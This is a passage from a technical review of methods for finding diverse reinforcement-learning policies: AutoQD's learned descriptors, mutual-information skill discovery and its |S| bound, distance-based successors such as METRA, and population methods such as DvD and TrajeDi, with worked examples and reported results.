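where c is a positive constant. All three terms shrink as n and D grow, and D needs to grow only in proportion to d.

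The published proof has a gap. It bounds the error in the squared distance, then uses an inequality in the wrong direction to bound the error in the distance itself. The inequality |x − y|² ≤ |x² − y²|, which holds for nonnegative numbers, repairs the step but gives a weaker error bound of √(3ε). The embeddings still converge to the MMD, but the repaired proof supports only a slower rate. The bound also guarantees nothing at the size of the experiments, because for a two-legged walker with d = 28 and D = 100, the exponent in the middle term is only about −0.05ε². A test on that walker is better evidence, as even 10 features gave competitive results.

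AutoQD uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each embedding from 100 dimensions to four, because a grid over 100 dimensions would have far too many cells to fill. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the archive held only the two routes, a single direction would capture all the variation, with the upper route at one end and the lower route at the other.

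AutoQD gives better policies more weight when it computes the directions. For an archive of m policies, it rescales the returns so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1, raises any value below 1/m to 1/m, and divides each value by the total. If the archive holds both routes and a policy that sits in a corner with a return of 0, the three weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. AutoQD then stretches each dimension so that the middle 90 percent of policies lie between −1 and 1.

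AutoQD runs CMA-MAE, a successor of CMA-ME, for 500 iterations. At iterations 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300, it repeats the PCA on the embeddings of the current archive and recomputes the policies' descriptors using the new directions. The random features stay the same throughout.

### What AutoQD found

The experiments used six simulated robots with three seeds each. RegularQD, the main baseline, ran the same search with hand-made descriptors, mostly the share of time each foot touches the ground. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis put the policies from every method into an archive based on the hand-made descriptors and computed its QD-score.

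They also reported the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different policies a collection contains. Make a table of the similarities between all n policies, with 1 for identical policies and 0 for completely different ones, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix add up to 1, and the Vendi score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ · ln λᵢ).

For two policies with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The score is 1 if the policies are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common, and 1.75 if k = 0.5. Adding copies of one policy doesn't raise the score much and can lower it.

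| Robot | QD-score, AutoQD (× 10,000) | QD-score, RegularQD | QD-score, AURORA | Vendi, AutoQD | Vendi, RegularQD | Vendi, AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
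| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

AutoQD had the highest QD-score on all six robots, even though the scoring used descriptors that only RegularQD had optimized for. Archive size partly explains this. Every method divided each descriptor dimension into ten intervals, so AutoQD's four dimensions gave it 10,000 cells. RegularQD had one dimension per foot, so it had only 100 cells for a two-footed robot and 10 for the one-footed Hopper, and it filled nearly all of them. The archive used for scoring was finer, since AutoQD's policies for BipedalWalker occupied 332 cells in it, more than RegularQD could have filled. The result for Ant is stronger evidence for AutoQD because Ant has four feet, so both methods had 10,000 cells, and AutoQD still scored twice as high.

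AURORA may have scored low partly because, in this comparison, it encoded only the last state of an episode, which contains little information about a gait. LSTM-AURORA, which encodes the whole trajectory, had a higher QD-score than AURORA on every robot, though the difference on HalfCheetah was negligible. The Vendi score somewhat favors AutoQD because it measures similarity with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses, although the evaluation used a separate and larger set of random features.

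AutoQD did less well on two robots. On HalfCheetah, it found many policies that slide forward close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements. These policies are varied but slow, and AutoQD's average return was 903, against 2,526 for RegularQD. On Walker2d, the descriptor gave too much weight to the feet. AutoQD found many variations in how the feet move but missed gaits that lift the legs fully, and RegularQD had a higher Vendi score, both with and without weighting by return.

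Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect the same cause in both cases: the search finds sliding and small foot movements early because they are stable, the PCA then picks directions that separate variations of these movements, and the search fills the archive with more of them. Weighting by return could make this worse by emphasizing an early but mediocre success. But turning the weighting off made no significant difference in a test on Walker2d with eight seeds.

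### Descriptors from judgments of similarity

Another way to learn a descriptor is to ask which policies look alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show an evaluator three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. If the answer is the second, training reduces

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the descriptors, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a required margin. Suppose the first two solutions are policies that take the upper route, one of them with a few bumps into the wall, and the third takes the lower route. If the current distances are 0.6 between the upper-route policies and 0.3 between the first and third, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.4. Training then pulls the upper-route policies together and pushes the lower route away until the second distance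 exceeds the first by 0.1. As the search finds new policies, the method collects new judgments about them and adjusts the descriptor.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm and a robot in a maze, but they simulated the judgments with a program that compared the true final positions of the hand or the robot. The experiment therefore shows how well comparisons can recover a known descriptor. The table gives QD-scores from 0 to 100, computed with the true positions. Each task has two columns, one counting everything a search found and the other counting only what its archive held at the end. The AURORA rows are for the version that retrains its autoencoder during the search.

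| Descriptor | Arm, ever found | Arm, final archive | Maze, ever found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from judgments | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| AURORA | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |

In the maze, all three searches found almost the same range of policies. But the archives with learned descriptors lost about half of the score, because policies with different final positions competed for the same place in the archive. This is a serious loss for enumeration, which yields only the policies that remain in the archive.

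*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learned a descriptor from preferences about diversity, and the learned space looked roughly like a rotated copy of the true one.

A model can replace the human evaluator. In a third experiment, Ding and colleagues searched for varied pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and used DreamSim, a model of how people perceive similarity between images, to answer the questions. The average DreamSim distance between pictures was 0.517, compared with 0.405 when they generated many pictures and kept those that best matched the prompt. In a blind study, participants judged the pictures from the search more diverse in 67 percent of responses and the others more diverse in 25 percent. Judging policies is harder than judging pictures because a difference may only show over a whole episode.

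A language model can also write the descriptor. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to choose four moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to write code that extracts information at those moments. This saves the designer work and may introduce ideas that the designer lacked. But the model must still specify the descriptor before the search.

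### Can a learned descriptor reveal what nobody anticipated?

A learned descriptor can preserve behavior that a hand-made one ignores, as with the robot that rolled onto its back, but someone still has to notice that behavior. To find examples for their paper, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis took the best fifth of each archive, selected ten policies that were far apart in the learned space, and watched them. They found five noticeably different behaviors for BipedalWalker and two for HalfCheetah.

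More fundamentally, learned descriptors depend on the policies the search has already found. A strategy that never enters the archive has no effect on the PCA or the autoencoder. In AutoQD, the directions stop changing after iteration 300, so a strategy that first appears later gets a descriptor learned from earlier strategies.

Compression also favors large, common variation, so it can hide a rare difference that matters. Suppose an archive for a delivery robot has a 10 by 10 grid with one policy in each cell. Three numbers describe each policy: the share of time the robot spends in the left corridor, the share at high speed, and the share with its arm inside a medicine cabinet that it should never open. The corridor share runs from 0 to 90 percent in steps of 10, the speed share runs from 0 to 45 percent in steps of 5, and each combination occurs once. Ninety-nine policies never open the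 cabinet. The other policy spends 50 percent of its time in the left corridor, 25 percent at high speed, and 10 percent with its arm in the cabinet.

| Quantity | Variance across the archive | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the left corridor | 0.0825 | 79.9% |
| Time at high speed | 0.0206 | 20.0% |
| Time in the cabinet | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

If all policies have equal weight and PCA keeps two dimensions, those dimensions are almost exactly the corridor and speed shares, and together they preserve 99.9 percent of the variance. Suppose the search then produces an honest policy with the same corridor and speed shares as the thief. Their descriptors differ by less than 0.001, while the cells are 0.1 and 0.05 wide, so the two compete for one cell. If the honest policy has a return of 0.91 and the thief 0.90, the archive discards the thief. The next time PCA runs, no policy in the archive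 opens the cabinet, so that quantity has zero variance and later descriptors will not reflect it unless the search finds another thief. If the thief has the higher return, it stays in the archive, but its descriptor is nearly identical to that of an honest policy.

An autoencoder has the same bias. Rebuilding every recording as if the cabinet had stayed shut adds only 0.0001 to its average squared error, while ignoring the corridor would add more than 800 times as much.

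A third dimension would distinguish the thief in this example, but a real robot's behavior varies in many more ways, and AutoQD keeps only four of 100 dimensions. It also averages over time, which makes brief events even harder to detect. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, a single step contributes at most a thousandth of the embedding, so one decisive action barely changes it unless the action affects what happens afterward. If two policies with different goals behave identically throughout training, no descriptor of that behavior can tell them apart.

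A designer who already knows that the cabinet matters can add a yes-or-no dimension for opening it, which doubles the grid to 200 cells and keeps both policies. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) offers a compromise that biases AURORA's descriptor toward behaviors that help with a chosen task, but someone must still choose a task in which the difference between the policies matters.

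## Skill discovery by mutual information, and how many policies it can find

MAP-Elites needs a descriptor, hand-made or learned, to decide which policies count as different. Skill discovery instead counts two policies as different if someone who watches only the states can tell which one is running. It trains a single policy network with an extra input z, and each value of z selects one skill. The algorithm draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. A second network, the discriminator, receives the visited states and outputs a probability for each skill. The policy earns a reward for reaching states from which the discriminator can identify z. Skill discovery keeps no archive, and the basic methods use no task reward.

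### The reward for being recognizable

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. With four equally likely skills, the uncertainty about z before the episode, its entropy H(Z), is ln 4 = 1.39. Observing a state leaves an average uncertainty H(Z | S), so the mutual information is

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

The mutual information is 0 if all skills visit the same states equally often, and 1.39 if no two skills visit the same state. Suppose one skill takes the upper route through the three-by-three maze and another takes the lower. If we leave out the exit, the routes share only the start, which takes up 29 percent of the discounted time, so the mutual information is 0.71 · ln 2 = 0.49.

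In terms of probabilities,

I(S; Z) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)],

where p(z | s) is the true probability that skill z is running, given that the agent is in state s. Computing it exactly would require the state distribution of every skill. The discriminator's estimate q(z | s) takes its place. In any given state, this substitution lowers the average by

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z | s) · log [p(z | s) / q(z | s)],

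the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Therefore

I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)].

The right side is a variational lower bound, and the expression inside the brackets is the policy's reward. Training the discriminator tightens the bound, and training the policy increases its value. With four equally likely skills, the reward depends on the discriminator's output as follows.

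| Probability given to the skill that is running | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3.3% (90% on one wrong skill) | −2.01 |
| 25% (pure guessing) | 0 |
| 90% | ln(0.9 / 0.25) = 1.28 |
| 99% | 1.38 |
| 100% | 1.39 |

The term −log p(z) is the same for every action when the skills are equally likely, but it matters when the agent can end an episode. Without it, no reward would be positive, so the agent would do best to end the episode as early as possible.

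### What the observer gets to see

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), a method from 2016, gives its discriminator only the final state. The two routes through the maze end at the same exit, so VIC's objective does not reward learning both.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, whose discriminator classifies each state separately and can tell the two routes apart after the first move. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. To stay recognizable while acting randomly, a skill must keep away from the others, or its random moves would carry it into their states.

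DADS replaces the discriminator with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and z. The reward is high when the next state is easy to predict with z and hard to predict without it. In the maze, z helps predict only the first transition, because an agent already in the top row can only be following the upper route.

VIC also learns how often to sample each skill, and this turned out to be harmful. Skills that were easy to recognize came up more often, so they received more training and became even easier to recognize. DIAYN keeps all skills equally likely. In a DIAYN experiment with 50 skills, learning the sampling distribution instead cut the effective number of skills, e^H(Z), about tenfold.

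### DIAYN's experiments

This worked without any task reward, which was surprising in 2018. A simulated cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. A second network that chose a new skill every ten steps got the cheetah over hurdles, a task on which standard reinforcement learning did poorly.

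The results were mixed as an enumeration of possible policies. Many of the cheetah's and hopper's skills earned a high return on the usual benchmark reward for running forward, although they were never trained on that reward. The four-legged ant's skills walked in many different curves, but none ran straight ahead and scored above 1,000, which is roughly what an ant earns by doing nothing. Standard methods trained on the reward reached between 700 and 2,000. So the ant's skills lacked running straight ahead, the behavior that people training an ant would expect first. A later section covers methods that add the task reward.

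Eysenbach and colleagues report that the seed had little effect on the skills, but an imitation test suggests that separate runs did not find identical ones. For "expert" behavior that no available skill had produced, they ran DIAYN with another seed. Across 600 of these expert trajectories, a set of 50 skills contained closer matches than a set of five.

### Policies as points in a polytope

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) determines how many different policies such a method could find with perfect training in a world with finitely many states. It describes each policy by its state distribution ρ(s), which is the occupancy measure summed over actions and scaled to total 1. With three states, every policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents spending all the time in one state.

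The environment rules out some of these points. For example, an agent that starts in state 1 can't spend all its time in state 2. The achievable points form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but in any number of dimensions. It has no dents, because flipping a coin to choose between two policies, as in the maze, gives a point on the line between their points. Some policy that ignores the past has the same state distribution as that coin flip. Every vertex, or corner, has a deterministic policy that produces it.

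If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to Σ ρ(s) · r(s), which is linear in ρ. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some vertex, though other points may tie with it, so every such reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Conversely, every vertex is optimal for at least one reward, and usually for many. For any vertex, some flat surface touches the polytope only there, and a reward that increases toward that surface makes the vertex optimal.

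Eysenbach and colleagues therefore define the vertex discovery problem as finding the smallest set of policies that includes at least one at every vertex. Such a set would be valuable for enumeration because it would contain an optimal policy for every reward defined on states.

The maze has nine vertices if the exit counts as an eighth state where the agent stays after arriving. Seven are policies that either stay at the start or go straight to another square and stay there. The other two reach the exit by the upper and the lower route. Every other deterministic policy either has the same state distribution as one of these nine or lies between vertices. For instance, pacing between the start and the corner above it is a mixture of staying at the start and going to the corner and staying there.

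### Why there are at most |S| skills

Let ρ_z be the state distribution of skill z and ρ̄ the average over all skills. Then

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) · D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄).

The mutual information is the average divergence (loosely, the distance) of the skills from their average. The argument has three steps and assumes an algorithm that maximizes the mutual information exactly, choosing both the skills and their probabilities.

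First, all skills in use are equally far from ρ̄. If one were farther away than another, moving a little probability from the nearer skill to the farther one would raise the mutual information. For the same reason, no unused policy is farther from ρ̄ than the skills in use.

Second, every skill is at a vertex. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this in a sentence, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller proof. If a skill were not at a vertex, it would be a mixture of two other achievable distributions. KL divergence is strictly convex, so the mixture would be closer to ρ̄ than at least one of the two. That one would be farther from ρ̄ than the skills in use, which the first step rules out.

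Third, under the regularity condition, there are at most |S| different skills, where |S| is the number of states. ρ̄ consists of |S| numbers that add up to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds an equation, because its distance from ρ̄ must equal the common one. More than |S| equations in |S| unknowns have no solution except by coincidence. The regularity condition excludes such coincidences by assuming that no more than |S| vertices are equally far from a single point. Giving z more than |S| values, or making it continuous, therefore only produces duplicates.

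The number of vertices can be much larger. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions, and in some environments each one has its own vertex. With 10 states and 4 actions, maximizing mutual information yields at most 10 skills, while there can be up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 vertices.

The maze is far below that limit, but its symmetry violates the regularity condition. At γ = 0.9, one optimal solution uses all nine vertices and gives each route to the exit a probability of 4 percent. Another drops the upper route, doubles the probability of the lower one and slightly adjusts the probabilities of the skills that stop on the way. Both solutions have the same ρ̄ and exactly the same mutual information, so a set of skills can maximize mutual information and still miss one of the two routes.

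An algorithm may also find fewer than |S| skills. Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state case where the algorithm learns only two, and the following numbers give the same result. Suppose the polytope is a triangle with a policy at each vertex.

| Policy | Time in state 1 | Time in state 2 | Time in state 3 | Divergence from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
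| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 |

The mutual information is highest when A and B each have probability one half. Giving C any probability lowers it, because C is too close to the average. But C spends twice as much time in state 3 as A or B does, so it is the only one of the three that is optimal for a reward on that state.

### What the theorem assumes, and what it grants

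The theorem assumes exact optimization and lets each skill be any policy, whereas real skills share one network that may be unable to represent some policies. It also leaves out DIAYN's bonus for random actions, which pulls skills away from the vertices. For example, in a square grid with two skills, a near-optimal solution for DIAYN is to divide the grid in half and have each skill wander evenly over its own half, so each skill's state distribution is a blend of many vertices.

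The bound is useless for a robot with continuous joint angles, because such a robot has infinitely many states. The practical limit is that training becomes unstable with large numbers of discrete skills. For this reason, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* gave skill-discovery methods fewer skills than a MAP-Elites archive has cells.

Because rewards depend only on states, two policies with the same state distribution count as one, even if they choose different actions. Letting the discriminator see actions raises the bound to |S| · |A|, or 40 in the example with 10 states, but the extra skills may differ only in their actions. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' three-state examples, the versions with and without actions each covered three of the six vertices. Training a separate policy to repeat each possible state-action pair can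 also miss optimal policies. Eysenbach and colleagues constructed a small world where none of those policies is optimal for a reward for being in either of two states.

The theorem also supports pretraining with mutual information. Suppose pretraining fixes a starting distribution ρ, and an adversary then picks the reward. The agent moves to a new distribution ρ*, and its loss is its regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) plus D(ρ* ‖ ρ) for the change. The starting distribution with the lowest worst-case loss is ρ̄, the average of the mutual-information skills, and that loss equals the maximum mutual information.

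This also explains why C is missing. In the three-state example, the worst case has an adaptation penalty of 0.31, while a reward that favors C has a penalty of at most 0.04, because C is already close to the average. Maximizing mutual information selects the extremes that determine the best starting point and leaves out policies that are easy to reach from there. The resulting set is reasonable preparation for an unknown task but a poor list of possible policies. The analysis also idealizes adaptation by assuming that the agent can change its state distribution directly, as if it already knew how every change to its network would affect where it goes.

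Ji and colleagues study a more practical kind of adaptation, in which the agent picks the existing skill with the highest reward. If the reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance |S|, the expected result is at least about half the mutual information. But more mutual information doesn't always mean a better result. Two outcomes that the agent controls reliably can have higher mutual information than three that it controls loosely, even though the three give a better result. The guarantee doesn't hold in continuous spaces, because any number of skills can be perfectly distinguishable while all staying within a tiny region where a smooth reward barely varies.

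### Rewarding distance as well as difference

Practitioners had run into this problem years earlier. Mutual information doesn't change if every movement shrinks to a thousandth of its size, as long as the discriminator can still tell the results apart. In the four-skill example, a skill that the discriminator recognizes with 99 percent probability can gain at most 0.01 more reward per step. A robot can therefore earn nearly the full reward by holding a slightly different pose for each skill. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) was an early attempt to reward skills for getting far from the start.

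Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, put such methods into a general form. A learned function φ maps each state to a point in the same space as z, which is now a vector. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.

The reward is high when the agent moves far in the direction of z. The constraint prevents φ from inflating small movements, since two states can't be farther apart on the map than the chosen distance d allows. Over an episode, the rewards sum to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, where s_T is the last state, because the intermediate terms cancel. If φ is the position and z points east, ending up 5 meters east earns 5 and ending up 5 centimeters east earns 0.05, even though a discriminator might recognize both equally well.

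The skills learned depend on the choice of d. An earlier method used the straight-line distance between state vectors. In a task with a robot arm and an object on a table, that method and DIAYN both learned to move the gripper around and ignored the object, since moving the arm was enough to score well. Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD) instead uses −log p(s′ | s), the rarity of a transition under the current skills. Once the arm can reach everywhere, its movements are common and earn little reward, while moving the object is still rare and earns more. With this reward, the arm learned to push the object in many directions.

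*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This temporal distance doesn't depend on how the state is recorded, so it also works with camera images, where pixel differences mean little. METRA derives its reward by replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It was the first method of its kind to find varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone.

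Later work mostly keeps this form and adds knowledge about which differences matter. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) treats d as replaceable and steers the search with large pretrained models. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds in the symmetries of the environment, and *COLLIE* (2026) guides the search within a latent space organized by meaning. Other recent work still uses mutual information. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) combines it with recorded reference motions for robots with many joints, and *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to language models, so that different values of z produce different ways of answering. The two families may also overlap, since *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes an analysis that treats METRA itself as a form of mutual-information skill learning.

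### Do the successors escape the bound?

The proof of the |S| bound relies on KL divergence, so it doesn't carry over to the distance-based methods. Those methods help skills travel farther, but they don't necessarily find more of the vertices. Apart from the effect of discounting, METRA's total reward depends only on the first and last states. In a deterministic world with a fixed start, each z therefore has a best final state, and there are at most |S| of those, however many directions z can take. Both routes to the maze's exit earn the same total, so METRA's reward doesn't favor learning both any more than VIC's does.

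Some methods can in theory exceed this bound. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an objective that finds more of the potentially optimal policies than mutual information does. It also proposes PWSEP, an algorithm based on the Wasserstein distance, which Yang and colleagues say can in theory discover all of them.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, solve vertex discovery by showing that it is equivalent to a known multi-objective problem, finding an optimal policy for every weighting of the objectives. Here each state is an objective, and its weight is the reward for being there. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a weighting for which the current set of policies might not be good enough, trains a policy for it, and adds the policy if it is an improvement. It stops when no weighting is left to improve.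 The number of policies it can find is not bounded by |S|, but each new vertex requires at least one full training run. The obstacle is now the number of vertices, since a world with a million of them needs at least a million runs.

### Skill discovery against quality-diversity search

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* compared the two approaches. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues ran four methods from each side for two hours per task on one graphics processor. The skill-discovery methods also received the task reward. To score the skill-discovery methods as archives, the researchers sorted all their policies from training, including intermediate ones, into the same 1,024 cells they used for MAP-Elites. The table shows median QD-scores in thousands for two methods from each side.

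| Task | DIAYN + reward | DADS + reward | MAP-Elites | PGA-MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, run forward past a trap | 227 | 242 | 453 | 789 |
| Ant, maze | 918 | 912 | 2,980 | 2,740 |
| Point, maze | 40 | 4 | 422 | 392 |
| Ant, run forward | 129 | 288 | 908 | 919 |
| Ant, save energy | 40 | 305 | 304 | 158 |
| Walker, run forward | 492 | 389 | 645 | 823 |
| Cheetah, run forward | 1,680 | 831 | 3,050 | 2,980 |

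Quality-diversity search did better on every task but one, where DADS matched MAP-Elites. That tie depended on the methods' settings. When the team varied them on that task and the three running tasks, MAP-Elites had the higher median score on all four. The skill-discovery methods were better at finding a single good policy, with the highest maximum fitness on four of the seven tasks.

The QD-score favors the two methods in the right-hand columns because they searched with the same descriptors that the scoring used. The researchers partly corrected for this by having the skill-discovery methods vary the robot's position on the four tasks where position was the descriptor. They also ran tests that don't depend on a descriptor, in which they changed the gravity or weakened a leg and then picked the best existing policy without further training. With changes below 50 percent, PGA-MAP-Elites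 and the skill-discovery methods did about equally well, and plain MAP-Elites did worse. A quality-diversity method was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme conditions. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40 percent of its performance and the skill-discovery methods lost at least 60 percent.

In a final test, a controller was trained to get the cheetah over hurdles by switching between policies found by a single method. It cleared several in a row only with policies from PGA-MAP-Elites or from DIAYN with the task reward, and these two did about equally well. Plain MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score on the cheetah, but its policies failed at the hurdles.

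## Rewarding a population for taking different trajectories

Basic skill discovery ignores the task, so a skill that solves it turns up only by chance. Population methods start from the task reward instead. They train M policies at the same time and maximize

J(π₁) + … + J(π_M) + λ · Div(π₁, …, π_M),

where J is a policy's return, Div measures how much behavior varies across the population, and the weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. There is no archive and no grid, so everything depends on Div.

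### Average distance and the determinant

The obvious choice for Div is the average distance between pairs of policies, but maximizing it can reduce the number of distinct behaviors in the population. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each policy. Four policies evenly spaced from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.56. If two of them move to 0 and the other two to 1, the average rises to 0.67, the highest possible value, but the population now contains two behaviors instead of four.

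*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano et al., 2020) gives an example with five optimal policies. Describing each policy by the actions it picks places the five at the corners and center of a square with sides of length 2. The average distance between pairs of policies is 1.93. Replacing the center policy with a second copy of a corner policy raises the average to 2.05, so a population with only four of the five solutions scores higher than one with all five.

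Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), uses a kernel to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, puts the ratings in a matrix and takes the determinant as Div. Suppose the population consists of three policies for the three-by-three maze, with these similarities:

| | Upper route | Lower route | Upper route with bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lower route | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
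| Upper route with bumps | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

For three policies with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the determinant is

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²,

which is 0.32 here. If the third policy is an exact copy of the first, the similarities are 0.3, 1 and 0.3, and the determinant is 0. The average dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) barely registers the copy, since it only falls from 0.53 to 0.47.

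Geometrically, each policy is an arrow of length 1, and the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. With three arrows, the volume is zero if two point in the same direction, wherever the third points, or if all three differ but lie in one plane.

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that this can work in a world with finitely many states. If there are at least M optimal policies, and every other policy falls short by more than some Δ, then for some λ only a population of M different optimal policies maximizes the objective. The determinant never exceeds 1, so with λ below Δ, no gain in diversity can make up for the reward lost by including a suboptimal policy, and any duplicate makes the determinant 0.

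The gap is a strong assumption, because if policies can act at random, an upper-route policy that bumps the wall once in a million episodes is almost optimal. The theorem also counts policies as different if they differ only in squares that neither visits, so two of three "different" optimal maze policies can take the same route.

DvD adjusts λ during training, choosing between 0 and 0.5 before each update and favoring the value that has more often led to a higher return. On a task where a wall separates a point robot from its goal, a population of five got around the wall with all ten seeds, while the same optimizer without a diversity term failed. On a simulated cheetah and ant with rewards for running both forward and backward, populations of three learned both directions. On a humanoid running task, where standing still earns about 5,000, five policies reached a median best return of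 6,091, against 5,654 for five policies without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single policy. A version of novelty search that updates one policy at a time often started well and then abandoned successful behavior for something new.

### TrajeDi: comparing whole trajectories

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare the trajectories that policies produce. Their measure, TrajeDi, generalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For n policies,

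JSD = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) · log [P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ)],

where τ is a trajectory and P̄ is the average of the n distributions. The JSD is 0 if all policies produce the same trajectories equally often. It reaches its maximum, ln n, if no trajectory could have come from two of them. It equals the mutual information between the trajectory and the policy that produced it, so it is the skill-discovery objective for an observer who sees the entire episode.

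The observer can identify a policy from a trivial difference in behaviour. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of all the policy's actions and of the environment's responses. The responses are equally likely under every policy, so they cancel when the observer compares the trajectory's probability under different policies, leaving only the actions. A single distinctive action is therefore enough to identify the policy. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at one moment instead of learning another way to walk.

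TrajeDi therefore computes a separate comparison around each time step t, in which distant actions count for less. It replaces the probability of the whole trajectory with

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Πₜ′ πᵢ(aₜ′ | sₜ′)^w, where w = γ^|t − t′|,

and averages the resulting log ratios over all steps. This γ is unrelated to the discounting of rewards. At γ = 1 every action has full weight and the result is the ordinary JSD. At γ = 0 only the action at step t counts.

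The table compares two policies over episodes of 100 steps. In the first row, they act alike except at step 50, where each picks its own most likely action with 99 percent probability and the other policy's with 1 percent. In the second row, they differ that much at every step.

| Difference between the policies | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action in 100 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
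| Every action | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The finger-wiggler gets 92 percent of the maximum score without discounting, so a search can gain almost nothing by finding a new gait. With discounting at γ = 0.5, the finger-wiggler gets about 5 percent.

But discounting makes the measure local without helping it distinguish important differences from trivial ones. At γ = 0, an upper-route and a lower-route policy that differ only at the start score a quarter of the maximum. A policy that makes harmless changes to its actions at every step scores far higher.

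### Zero-shot coordination

Lupu and colleagues wanted diverse policies as training partners because agents that learn a cooperative game by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions, which fail with anyone else. In zero-shot coordination, the players agree on a training method, learn what the task is, train separately, and then play together without time to adapt. The purpose is to build agents that can cooperate with people, who can't agree on arbitrary conventions with a machine in advance. The self-play score measures how well an agent plays with itself, and the cross-play score how well separately trained agents play together.

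TrajeDi trains a population of agents along with a common best response, an extra agent that has to play well with every member. The objective adds up the best response's returns with each member, the self-play returns and a weighted diversity term. A convention that works with many different partners is more likely to work with a new one.

Lupu and colleagues first tested this on a game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Ten combinations give the full reward of 1. In eight of them, each row works only with its own column, while the other two share a column, so a player who picks that column succeeds with either row. A best response can cooperate perfectly with two different partners only if they use those two rows, so the diversity bonus pushes the population toward those rows. In 50 runs with populations of two, the best responses cooperated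 as well with each other as with themselves. Fifty agents trained alone, and 50 best responses to populations trained without the bonus, did only slightly better than chance in cross-play.

The regularized populations coordinate very well, but they are a misleading guide to which policies ordinary training could produce. They contain the same two of the ten solutions each time, while the poor cross-play of the individual agents implies that ordinary training ends in many different solutions.

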